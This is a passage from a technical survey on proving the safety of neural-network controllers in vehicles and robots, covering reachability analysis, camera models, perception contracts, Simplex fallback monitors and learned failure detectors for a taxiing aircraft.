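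*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026) mistakenly used the must-reach definition for unsafe sets as well. Under that definition, the car at 13 m would pass as safe. Its optimisation problem does cover every state that may reach the target, so the error was in the definition, not the computation. The March paper defines both sets.

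To find an inner set, the FaBRIC methods search an outer set for a large box that passes a forward check. A box passes if an outer approximation of the states reachable from it lies entirely within the goal. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre until it passes. CRISP simulates sample points, keeps those that reach the goal and fits the largest box inside their convex hull. CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains no failed samples. This approach suits sets with holes but requires a harder optimisation.

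CRISP gave the best results overall, although its boxes are small. For the medium-sized attitude network, it took 5,724 s to find a box with a volume of 0.00067, while the goal has a volume of 1. BURNS, the only earlier tool for such sets, found larger boxes than CRISP on TORA but none on the two harder problems.

### Joining forward and backward analysis

Forward and backward analysis both lose precision with every step, so FaBRIC runs each for only part of the horizon. It takes F steps forward from the starting region and B steps backward from the target. To prove that the system avoids failure, every forward set must not overlap the failure set, and the last one must also not overlap any of the backward sets. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the last forward set must lie inside the inner must-reach set.

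Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so at least three quarters of the steps are forward. For example, the unicycle's 50 steps include 47 forward and 3 backward. The next table compares FaBRIC with forward analysis alone, again for the medium-sized networks. A single forward run can prove both properties, but FaBRIC requires a separate run for each, so the last column gives the total for FaBRIC's two runs.

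| | Forward only | FaBRIC, avoid failure | FaBRIC, reach goal | FaBRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 s | 6.6 s | 10.1 s | 16.7 s |
| Unicycle | 1,158 s | 260 s | 261 s | 521 s |
| Attitude | 5,823 s | 3,459 s | 7,350 s | 10,808 s |

FaBRIC is clearly worthwhile for the unicycle, which has a long horizon. For the attitude problem it helps only if the designer needs nothing beyond the safety proof, and for TORA it only adds work. The proof holds for just one starting region, but a monitor must work from whatever state the system is in, so the backward sets are the most useful part of this work for monitoring.

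### When certification fails

If an outer set overlaps the starting region, the controller may still be safe, because the overlap may come entirely from over-approximation. Kresse and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide reachability exactly for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. More computing time may therefore never settle a doubtful case.

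ReachECO repairs unsafe controllers, but it requires a controller that divides the state space into cells with one fixed action each, which an ordinary neural network does not do. When forward analysis finds a set of states that it cannot certify as safe, the algorithm looks for a different action that keeps the system safe from those states. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier, so the algorithm goes back one step and tries again with a longer look-ahead. It then changes the action only in the affected cells. ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers in three benchmarks.

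### Small networks, short horizons and known models

The controllers in these experiments are small. The largest FaBRIC network has 1,000 hidden units and the largest of Rober and colleagues has 40, while even the reduced TaxiNet takes 128 pixel values as input. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) adapted the CROWN-based method to larger networks, image classifiers with 90,000 to 2.3 million parameters, and looked for the inputs in a small box that lead to a chosen output. In 105 of 108 runs, the CROWN-based outer set was the entire box, so it ruled out no inputs. Their own method did better, but its inner sets also shrank as the networks grew, in some cases to a few percent of the true set.

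The backward horizons are also short. Five steps cover half a second for TORA and the attitude problem and one second for the unicycle, compared with ten seconds in the TaxiNet studies. A monitor with such a short horizon may warn too late for the fallback to work, as in the braking example, unless the system's one-step set already lies inside the failure set.

In November 2026, Albool and Shoukry computed backward sets for a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, over up to 20 steps. Its network has one hidden layer of 128 units with polynomial activations instead of ReLU. To make the computation possible, they replaced the simulator's physics with a linear approximation along a recorded run and analysed only a small box of states around it. They found states from which the model is certain to fall and others from which it is certain not to. These guarantees hold only for the linear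 model, not for the simulator or a real robot, because the approximation can break down when a foot touches the ground earlier or later than in the recording.

Every guarantee of this kind depends on the model in the same way. A designer can allow for small modelling errors by adding disturbances, but has to know how large the errors can be. The operating domain is also an assumption, because the analysis leaves out every state outside it. The FaBRIC paper's appendix limits the unicycle's speed to between −1 and 1 but starts the car at about 1.5. This is probably a misprint, because a backward set computed on that domain would omit every state at the car's starting speed.

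## Mathematical models of the camera for closed-loop proofs

Because a camera simulator supplies no formula for the sensor S, researchers who want a proof replace S with a model g that a verification program can analyse:

I = g(x, z), with z in Z

The latent variables z account for differences between images from the same state, such as in lighting, and Z is the range they may take. Joining the model to the controller gives a function π(g(x, z)) that computes a command from the few numbers in x and z. The methods for controllers that read the state then apply, provided they consider every z in Z at every step.

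### Generated images

Katz and colleagues built a mathematical model of the camera for the small TaxiNet network in 2021. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. The generator takes the cross-track position, the heading and two latent variables, and returns an 8 × 16 image. The latent variables are meant to capture changes along the runway, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Most verification tools could not handle the original generator, so the researchers trained a simpler network of four 256-unit layers to imitate it.

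They divided the states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all latent values. These angles give a box of possible next states. As in the grid method of Tabbara and colleagues, the analysis assumes that the aircraft may move to any cell the box touches. A cell is safe if no sequence of such moves leads from it off the runway. The remaining cells form an outer approximation of the tube over an unlimited horizon, for an aircraft whose controller receives generated images.

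In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) identified two reasons this method overestimates the set of reachable states. Within one step, it combines the extreme steering angles with the extreme states of a cell, although the two may never occur together. Between steps, it enlarges the result to whole cells. They address the first problem by analysing the generator, controller and dynamics as one function, and the second by chaining several steps of that function together before enlarging the result to whole cells.

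From a single starting cell, the original method gives 55 possible cells after two steps, and the improved method gives 25. The region near the centreline where the aircraft finally settles shrinks from 661 cells to 240, a reduction of 64%. The paper's conclusion misstates this as a reduction of 175%, which is how much larger the original region is than the improved one.

The same paper introduced a harder test, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The controller receives a 32 × 32 grey image and the car's speed 20 times a second. A grid of 100 × 100 cells covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, not even the one where the car is almost stationary and about 60 m away. Such a car moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but its box of next states touches the neighbouring cell, which is 60 cm long. The analysis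 must then allow for the car being anywhere in that cell, and over repeated steps the set of possible positions spreads to the obstacle. Chaining three steps proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues settled all of these cells using the same image generator. They looked for crashes by simulation, then ran a forward analysis and split the cells it could not decide. For the cells that remained, they combined forward and backward analysis, as in FaBRIC. This step settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells.

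| Verifier and images | GPU-hours | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey, GAN | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey, GAN | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour, new model | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The computing times are not strictly comparable, because Cai and colleagues do not specify their hardware. In the last row, the procedure had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. That run also used a simpler perception network than the one in the released benchmark, which contains attention layers that are hard to bound.

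The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning. Cai and colleagues let four latent variables vary by ±0.01 in the braking test, and nobody can tell which weather or lighting that range covers. In the new model in the last row, by Akinwande and colleagues, each latent variable is a physical quantity with a stated range. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent variables change only its appearance. The proof lets them take new values at every step, so it also covers conditions that change during a run.

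In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so their model returns exactly one 96 × 96 image per state. On four control problems over 20 steps, the bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But the model ignores all variation between images from the same state, so a proof for a clear morning does not apply to the evening.

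### Images computed from a known scene

If the designer has a complete 3D model of the surroundings, the rules of computer graphics can replace the learned generator. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) computes an interval image from a scene made of coloured triangles and a small region of camera positions. The interval image gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit for red, green and blue, and every image the camera could take from the region lies within these limits.

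Objects that hide one another make this difficult. For each pixel, the algorithm bounds the distance to every triangle that might appear there. If a red triangle always covers the pixel at a distance of 10 to 10.5 m and a green one is at least 20 m away, the pixel is red. If the red triangle covers the pixel from only some of the positions, the limits on the pixel's colour must also include the colours behind the triangle. A verifier then finds every direction the network could choose for an image within the limits, and the algorithm moves the region in each one. When a path hits an object, the algorithm divides the region further to check whether the collision is real.

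The test systems were a road-following drone and a warehouse robot with 49 × 49 colour images, and the property to prove was that the vehicle reaches its target region without a collision. In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, the method proved this for a flight of 6.5 m in 48 minutes. An earlier exact method, AirVerif, divides space into regions from which the image is identical. After more than nine hours, it had not found all of these regions even for the starting position. AirVerif hung on every scene with more than 700 edges, but on the smaller scenes it was often as fast as the new method or faster. The new method took about 3.4 days on a model of London with 68,400 edges, and five tests over 25.5 m were still undecided after 20 hours.

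The proof is exact for the synthetic scene, but it holds only if the camera always points the same way and nothing else moves. It therefore could not cover TaxiNet, whose camera turns with the aircraft.

Simpler scenes allow a less laborious geometric model. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, divide the picture into parts that each shift or rotate as the state changes. For one moving part in front of a background, a pixel is

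Y = α·Y_part + (1 − α)·Y_background

where α is the part's opacity at that pixel. The method bounds α and the colour of each part by linear functions of its position or angle, combines the bounds for the whole image and passes them through the controller and the dynamics.

The tests used a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the image takes 4 to 26 s per step, not counting the rest of the analysis. The method produces an outer bound on the states reachable over several steps. According to the paper, earlier methods could not produce such a bound for the cart or the arm under these transformations, even for one step. The method requires images that divide cleanly into parts with known motions, as these drawings do but images of a street do not.

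### Perception error as a disturbance

A designer can also leave images out of the proof and bound only the error in the network's estimate. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, do this for linear dynamics with the control law u = K x̂. If the estimate x̂ is always within η of the true state, the set of possible states grows by

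X_{t+1} = (A + BK)X_t ⊕ BK[−η, η] ⊕ W

Here A and B describe the dynamics, W contains the effects of all other disturbances, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the next. The bound η comes from analysing the network over a range of disturbed images. It bounds the true estimation error only under the paper's assumption that the network is exactly right on undisturbed images, which TaxiNet does not satisfy.

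For a backward tube, the estimation error replaces the worst-case disturbance. Suppose the aircraft is again 9 m from the centreline with its nose 15 degrees outward, and its heading estimate is perfect. If the cross-track estimate is wrong by at most 1 m, the aircraft turns back at about 9.9 m however the error varies. If the estimate can be wrong by 3 m, the aircraft may reach 10.1 m, so the tube includes the starting state.

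A single error bound for all states is looser than necessary in most of them when the errors are concentrated in a few places, as TaxiNet's are near the runway edges. A perception contract instead assigns each state x a set M(x) that should contain the network's estimate. The proof then covers every estimate in M(x) at every step. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) constructs such sets from data and the safety requirement for a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates. The analysis gives the states and conditions under which the system is safe, and it identified a low sun as a condition that might make it unsafe.

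The proof is rigorous if the contract holds, but someone still has to show that it holds. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that researchers check this empirically, using recorded inputs and outputs, because the perception system depends on its surroundings in complex ways.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the bound with probabilities. They divide the taxiing aircraft's states into 15 classes and count how often Boeing's full-size TaxiNet reports each class when another is correct. These frequencies become the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Failure means drifting more than 8 m from the centreline or pointing more than 35 degrees away from it. They assume at least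 a 90% probability that the aircraft starts in the central class, near the centreline and pointing roughly along it.

Over 40 steps, the worst-case failure probability is 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Mixing the two sets of images gives 30.7%, which is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. Preparing the calculation took 80 s on a laptop, and the network's size hardly matters because the method uses only its outputs.

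A Markov chain, however, draws each error independently of the last. Real errors can persist, as when the same runway marking causes the network to err in one image after another. Because a persistent error keeps steering the aircraft the same way, while independent errors tend to cancel out, the calculated probability may be too low.

### Whether the proof covers the real camera

The objection that a proof covers the real vehicle only as far as its model matches the camera applies to all these methods, and Cai and colleagues accept it for their own work. For the models that produce images, a sufficient condition for the proof to carry over is

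π(S(x, d)) ∈ { π(g(x, z)) : z in Z }

for every state x on the vehicle's path and all outside conditions d it meets. The dynamics must be right as well. The real and modelled images need not look the same, as long as the real image produces a command that the proof has considered.

Katz and colleagues measured the mismatch by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest image that their generator can produce. These distances show whether the generator has missed part of the runway, but they are not zero, and a small difference in pixels can change the command. Julian and colleagues had already found sequences of image noise that steer the aircraft off the runway.

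Comparing the controller's commands is more informative than comparing images. For a car that has to climb a hill, Geng and colleagues trained one model to match the important parts of the images and another to match the commands as well. The first had the smaller image error, but its paths differed from the real ones by 3.05% of the state range, compared with 0.07% for the second. A designer could also widen every range of commands in the proof by the largest mismatch found. This would cover the real camera wherever the mismatch is no larger, but the mismatch is measured on a finite set of images, so it could be larger on others. The "real" images in this study came from a simulator, as did those used by Katz and colleagues and by Akinwande and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera.

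Restricting the system to places with known geometry removes the errors of a learned generator. This is reasonable for a warehouse, where the operator controls the lighting and layout, but a moved pallet or a new reflection still invalidates the scene model. Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests in which most safe simulated runs stayed safe in reality and most unsafe ones could be reproduced. This is good evidence that simulation is useful, but agreement in most runs is not enough to transfer a proof about every path from simulation to reality.

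Statistical validation can bound how often the contract fails on real images. As in the simulation checks on neural reachable tubes, if 688 random real images contained no violation, we could conclude with 99.9% confidence that the contract fails on at most 1% of such images. But a ten-second run at 20 images a second uses 200 images, and if each had an independent 1% chance of breaking the contract, 87% of runs would contain at least one violation. To keep the risk below 1% per run with the same confidence, adding up the risks of the individual images, we would need about 138,000 images without a violation.

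The designer could instead sample 688 complete runs and check the contract throughout each one. But the same runs would also show how often the vehicle fails, with no need for a proof. The contract is still useful because it can reveal a perception error that caused no crash, and because the designer can reuse it for a new controller if the vehicle still encounters the same kinds of images. Neither method covers conditions missing from the sample, so runs recorded in summer give no guarantee for snow.

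## Switching to a fallback controller at the edge of the safe set

A proof about a camera-based controller depends on a model of the camera. A runtime monitor can avoid this dependence because it only has to establish that the fallback could still take over successfully, without predicting what the learned controller will do. This depends on the fallback's reachable tube, which a designer can compute without rendering images if the fallback does not use the camera.

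Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student drives as long as the instructor can step in.

### The switching rule

Let V_F be the value function of the system under the fallback, with the worst disturbance the designer wants to allow for. Every Δt seconds, the monitor runs these steps:

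1. Read the current state x.
2. Look up V_F(x).
3. If V_F(x) > m, leave the learned controller in charge until the next check.
4. Otherwise, hand control to the fallback.

The margin m allows for what can happen between two checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to choose it, which is to shrink the recoverable region according to how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts. In terms of the value function,

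m = Δt × (the fastest rate at which V_F can fall)

In the braking example, the fallback needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. With a check every 40 ms, the car covers 0.4 m between checks, so the monitor switches to the fallback at 10.4 m from the wall. If the car is at 10.41 m at one check, it is at 10.01 m at the next, and the fallback can still stop it in time. This assumes that the learned controller never accelerates the car. If it could accelerate at 3 m/s², the margin would have to be about 0.64 m, because the car could gain speed between checks and need more distance to stop. Any delay in the computer or the brakes adds to Δt.

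A monitor that sees the learned controller's next command can use a smaller margin. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm that predicts the state at the next check under that command and accepts the command only if the predicted state is still safe under the fallback. If the learned controller is braking at 4 m/s², V_F falls by only 0.08 m in 40 ms, so the handover can wait longer. (One worked example in their tutorial has the inequality the wrong way round, which would put the backup controller in charge everywhere except near the boundary.)

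### Switching early or late

The designer can use the learned controller's tube to determine whether an intervention is necessary and the fallback's tube to determine how long it can wait. Suppose the learned controller starts braking 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, which is too late for it to stop the car before the wall. An early rule, which switches as soon as the car is inside the learned controller's tube, activates the fallback immediately, and the car stops 1 m short of the wall. The late rule with a 0.4 m margin lets the learned controller brake until the car is 8 m from the wall and moving at 8.7 m/s. The fallback then stops it 0.4 m short.

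Early switching leaves more room for errors. However, it requires the learned controller's tube, which brings the difficulties of modelling a camera, and it takes control away in some cases where the network would have corrected itself. It is also unsafe on its own if the fallback is weaker than the learned controller. For example, a fallback that brakes at only 3 m/s² needs 16.7 m to stop, so a handover at 12.5 m ends in a crash at 5 m/s, although the learned controller would have stopped just in time. A designer who has both tubes can switch early but should still switch no later than the edge of the fallback's tube.

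Whether a switch to the fallback comes too early also depends on the people involved. In a 1995 study for the F-16 ground-collision system, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers then decided not to count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

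### What the guarantee requires

If V_F exceeds m at one check, it is still positive at the next, whatever the learned controller does in between. The fallback can therefore recover the system at the next check. The same reasoning applies to every later check, so the system never enters the failure set.

The safety guarantee requires the model of the motion and the limits on disturbances to be right. On the wet road, where the fallback brakes at only 4.5 m/s², a monitor designed for a dry road switches to the fallback 10.4 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 2.5 m/s. The same crash happens on a dry road if the designer computes V_F for the best possible braking but installs a fallback that brakes at 4.5 m/s².

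The monitor also needs the true state, so for a system such as TaxiNet it cannot rely on the camera network's estimate.

The fallback must also bring the system to a state where it can stay safe, because a tube with a ten-second horizon covers only those ten seconds. A car can do this by stopping, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues call a set of such safe end states a backup set, and their examples include circular holding patterns for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. The horizon only has to be long enough for the fallback to reach the backup set.

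### Precomputed safe sets on real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a monitor for a pole that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The state has four numbers, two angles and their rates of change. A network with 128 hidden units balances the pole, and a simple linear controller serves as the fallback. In place of a tube, the monitor uses an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback brings the pole back upright:

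xᵀPx < 1

Here P is a fixed matrix, and the left side grows as the pole moves away from balance. The monitor runs every 2 ms. Computing the left side takes at most 0.4 microseconds, and the switching logic takes at most 3.1 microseconds. Sending the state to the network and getting a command back takes up to 3.98 ms, just inside the 4 ms control period. The monitor can also switch if the command arrives late.

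In one test, a push disturbed the pole and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which rebalanced the pole, and the network then resumed control.

This monitor has no margin. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead, because a bad command could push the pole out of the recoverable region between checks. They left the prediction out to save time, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback never failed. This suggests that the ellipsoid is well inside the true recoverable region, but they note that sampling cannot guarantee it.

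Their other system is a rover that drives down a corridor using a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. As the rover approaches an obstacle, its monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops the rover. They set the distances for these steps by experiment because the wheels slip on the floor, so the rover has no reachability guarantee. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100 ms period. In a normal run at up to 1 m/s, the monitor never intervened. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, the monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and it finished the course without stopping.

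*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more ambitious version on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The learned controller is a network trained to imitate a human operator. The fallbacks are two versions of a standard path-following controller, one faster and the other able to recover from more states. Before operation, the method divides the possible sideways and heading errors into cells. For each fallback, it keeps the cells from which forward reachability analysis proves that the robot will return to a small region around the path within 3.5 s without straying more than 1 m from the path. This takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop.

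Because a sharp bend makes recovery harder, the method computes a separate safe set for each range of path curvature. During operation, the monitor estimates the range of curvatures ahead and accepts only states that belong to all the corresponding safe sets. This does not guarantee recovery if the curvature changes on the way, although Jäger and colleagues state that it does. A robot that starts in the safe sets for both a left and a right bend may leave the right-bend set while recovering in a left bend. If the path then bends right, the robot is no longer guaranteed to recover.

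The robot's simplified model was a bigger problem in practice. We can see this by comparing the real robot with 4,000 simulations that used the same equations as the proof. The simulations deliberately reversed the steering for three seconds, and predicting one control period (0.05 s) ahead kept the robot within 1 m every time. The real robot needed a much longer prediction. The table shows its largest deviation from circular paths of three curvatures.

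| Prediction | Faster fallback | Wider-recovery fallback | Both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 9.46 m | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 1.69 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0.57 m | 0.58 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. A longer prediction compensates for these omissions by making the monitor switch earlier, but the researchers found the right length by trial and error. The case for the real robot's safety therefore depends on the tests as well as the proof.

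With the monitor predicting 0.6 s ahead, the robot completed three runs on an urban track under neural network control. Excluding false alarms at the start and finish, the monitor intervened once per run on average, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. In the circular tests, each check took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms of the 50 ms control period.

### Handing control back

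A monitor that returns control as soon as V_F rises above m can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the monitor for the braking car assumes a wet road but the road is dry. The fallback then slows the car faster than predicted, so V_F rises above m and the learned controller regains control. If that controller still does not brake, V_F drops below m by the next check. The car alternates between coasting and full braking every few tenths of a second. Each handover is still safe, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such chatter can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

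The usual remedy is to require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues switch to the fallback when xᵀPx reaches 1 but return control only when it falls below 0.1. Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot is back in the small region around its path. Shrinking that region by 10% and 20% made no systematic difference in their simulations, probably because it already lies well inside the safe set.

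Other systems wait for a separate event. The F-16 system releases the controls once the aircraft is clear of the ground, and the rover needs a human operator to confirm a stop before it can continue. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be both safe and stable before the learned controller resumes. None of these rules ensures that the cause of the alarm has gone. If the same runway marking still misleads the network, the monitor will have to intervene again.

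### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a safety filter that acts at the edge of the best-control tube, where V = 0. The filter picks the command closest to the learned controller's among those that keep V from falling under the worst disturbance. For the braking car, this gives the same result as switching to the fallback controller, because only full braking keeps V from falling at that point. A vehicle with several controls may benefit more, since the filter can leave alone any control that does not affect V.

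To intervene more gradually, the filter has to start before the edge. Hobbs and colleagues describe control barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach the boundary. In a simple version, the command must satisfy

∇V·f(x, u) + kV ≥ 0

where k is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, kV is large and V may fall quickly. At the boundary, V may not fall at all. With k = 1 per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s does not have to brake 20 m from the wall. If it is still at that speed 15 m away, the filter requires at least 2.5 m/s² of braking, and at 10 m it requires the full 5 m/s². The intervention is smoother than a switch, but it starts much earlier.

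Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters eliminate chatter, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter as one of their weaknesses. Both can be right, because the correction varies smoothly in the ideal equations, but noise in the measured state can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly near the boundary. The filters also have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. This is quick if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, but otherwise it is hard to guarantee a solution in time.

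For systems with finitely many states and actions, the equivalent of a filter is a shield. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe shields that block an action only if safety could no longer be guaranteed after it.

Averaging the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them can be dangerous. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it. Jäger and colleagues mention this kind of cancellation as one reason blended controllers are hard to prove safe.

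### Computing reachability during operation

The monitor can analyze reachability while the vehicle is moving instead of relying on a precomputed safe set, which does not cover unexpected obstacles and may be impossible to compute for a system with many state variables. It computes all the states that the system could reach by the next check under the learned controller's proposed command, and then where the fallback could take the system from each of them. The monitor accepts the command only if every resulting path avoids the failure set and ends in the backup set.

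Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback then needs no prior proof. If it fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle can follow the last path that passed the check.

The computation has to finish in time, however. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, work out the timing for a monitor that observes the system every ε seconds, when the fallback needs h seconds to act. Each check must finish within ε and look ahead by

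2ε + h

A check may take ε seconds to return a result, which must then remain valid for another ε seconds, until the next result arrives. The fallback needs a further h seconds, so the check must look ahead 2ε + h seconds. For the car with a check every 40 ms and a stopping time of 2 s, the look-ahead is 2.08 s.

One monitor checks a neural certificate, a trained network B, which should be positive or zero in a safe region and negative at unsafe states. If B cannot fall below zero anywhere along the region's boundary, a system that starts inside stays inside. Proving this for the whole boundary in advance can take a very long time, so the monitor checks only the part the system could soon reach. At each step it computes a set that contains every state reachable within the look-ahead period, given the limits on the controls. If this set includes an unsafe state, the monitor searches between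 that state and the current one for a point where B = 0, and checks the certificate there and in neighbouring regions.

The test case was a satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 s. A conventional verifier took 50 s and 253 s to prove two small certificates correct and found an error in a third after 6 s. After two hours, it had not reached a result on a fourth, which had eight layers of 16 units. The monitor found violations in the fourth certificate during operation. Its computing time averaged less than 16 ms per step for every network, even with a look-ahead of 20 s, but the proof requires every check to finish in time.

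For the incorrect certificate with 16 layers, increasing the look-ahead from 4 s to 20 s raised the number of runs with an alarm from 5 to 181 out of 323. An alarm means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, but a collision may not follow. A longer look-ahead gives the fallback more time but also interrupts more runs that might have ended safely. Henzinger and colleagues caution that a satellite already close to the boundary may leave the safe region before any fallback can act.

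Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2021), in *Safety from in-the-loop reachability for cyber-physical systems*, predict the fallback's behaviour directly. Two simulated drones, with ten state variables in total, must stay within 0.25 m of a set position relative to each other. At each step, the program computes a box for each moment of the next 5 s, containing every state the drones could be in under the fallback, allowing for disturbances. It obtains all the boxes by simulating a single path of a system with twice as many variables. A filter then adjusts the commands so that one box lies entirely within the backup set and no earlier box touches the failure set.

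The reachability computation took 4.7 to 5.6 ms on a small onboard computer and the filter another 0.3 to 0.9 ms, which allowed up to 100 updates per second. In the test, a faulty controller commanded both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart. To save time, the program checked only six moments in each 5 s prediction, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

Some monitors for racing cars make a simpler check. *ReachFlow* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) verifies the near-future behaviour of a car driven by a reinforcement-learning controller and calls a fallback when it predicts a large deviation from the planned path. Musau and colleagues compute where a one-tenth-scale car could go under its current command, and switch to a fallback if that set overlaps an obstacle or the predicted positions of an opponent. They assume that the opponent briefly keeps its speed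 and direction, so the guarantee does not cover a sudden swerve. These checks also have to look far enough ahead to leave the fallback time to act, which the one-second check in the braking example did not do.

*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that combines a short-term check with a long-term one. The short-term check uses reachability analysis to predict whether the car could leave the track or hit an obstacle. The long-term check uses a formula, proved in advance with a theorem prover, to establish that the car can still reach its next waypoint at an acceptable speed. The fallback controller takes over from the neural network when the short-term check fails, but not when only the long-term check fails.

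This avoided many unnecessary interventions. On an L-shaped track, the long-term check raised alarms at several points even though the car was following its path well, while the short-term check raised none. On two other tracks, with bends unlike those in the training data, the car drove off the road when the network controlled it alone but stayed on the road with the monitor and fallback.

However, the scheme does not guarantee recovery. While the long-term check is failing, the monitor samples commands close to the last safe one and stores a state that passes both checks, for the fallback to aim at later. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a state depends on the sampling. They have not proved that the fallback's optimisation problem always has a solution, so the network can keep control until the fallback has no safe way back.

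## Failure detectors trained on images labelled by the tube

A monitor cannot reliably look up the taxiing aircraft's state in a tube if its only position estimate comes from TaxiNet. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by training a second network, a failure detector, to classify camera images directly as safe or unsafe. They use the tube only before operation, to label the simulated training images, so the monitor on the aircraft needs neither the state nor the tube. Chakraborty and colleagues extended the method in 2024 with neural reachable tubes and a guarantee on the detector's recall, the share of unsafe images it flags.

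### Labelling the images

The designer picks random states x and outside conditions d, renders the camera image for each pair and gives it the label

Y = 1 if (x, d) lies in the tube, otherwise Y = 0

A label of 1 marks the image as unsafe. Nobody has to look at the images, so the designer can label as many as the simulator can render.

For the 2023 detector, Gupta and colleagues computed 12 tubes on a grid, with an 8-second horizon. The tubes cover three runways (Grant County, Atlanta and Eielson in Alaska) at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., under clear and overcast skies. Sampling 20,000 random states for each tube gave 240,000 training images. The 2024 detector was trained on the same number of images from the same runways, again in the morning and at night, but its labels come from neural tubes with a 10-second horizon.

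Both detectors are versions of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier pretrained on general images. Each takes a colour image I of 224 × 224 pixels, far more detailed than the image TaxiNet receives, and returns σ(I), its estimate of the probability that the image is unsafe. Training took about an hour on one graphics card in 2023 and an hour and a half in 2024.

The tests took place at a time of day missing from the training data (5 p.m. in 2023, "evening" in 2024). They covered the three training runways and two new ones, at San Francisco and Newark.

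The detectors flagged images taken close to the runway edge and images with the side markings that TaxiNet mistakes for the centreline. On some runways, they correctly flagged a view by day and passed a similar view at night, when lights along the centreline help TaxiNet find its position. Chakraborty and Bansal had found such patterns only by inspecting failed runs by hand.

### Setting the alarm threshold

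The detector raises an alarm if

σ(I) ≥ 1 − q

The usual choice is q = 0.5, which flags an image when the classifier considers it more likely unsafe than safe. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted a recall of 99.5%, so they set q by conformal prediction, using unsafe images only:

1. Collect n unsafe images that played no part in training.
2. Give each one the score s = 1 − σ(I), which is high when the classifier wrongly takes the image for safe.
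3. Sort the scores and set q to the k-th lowest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

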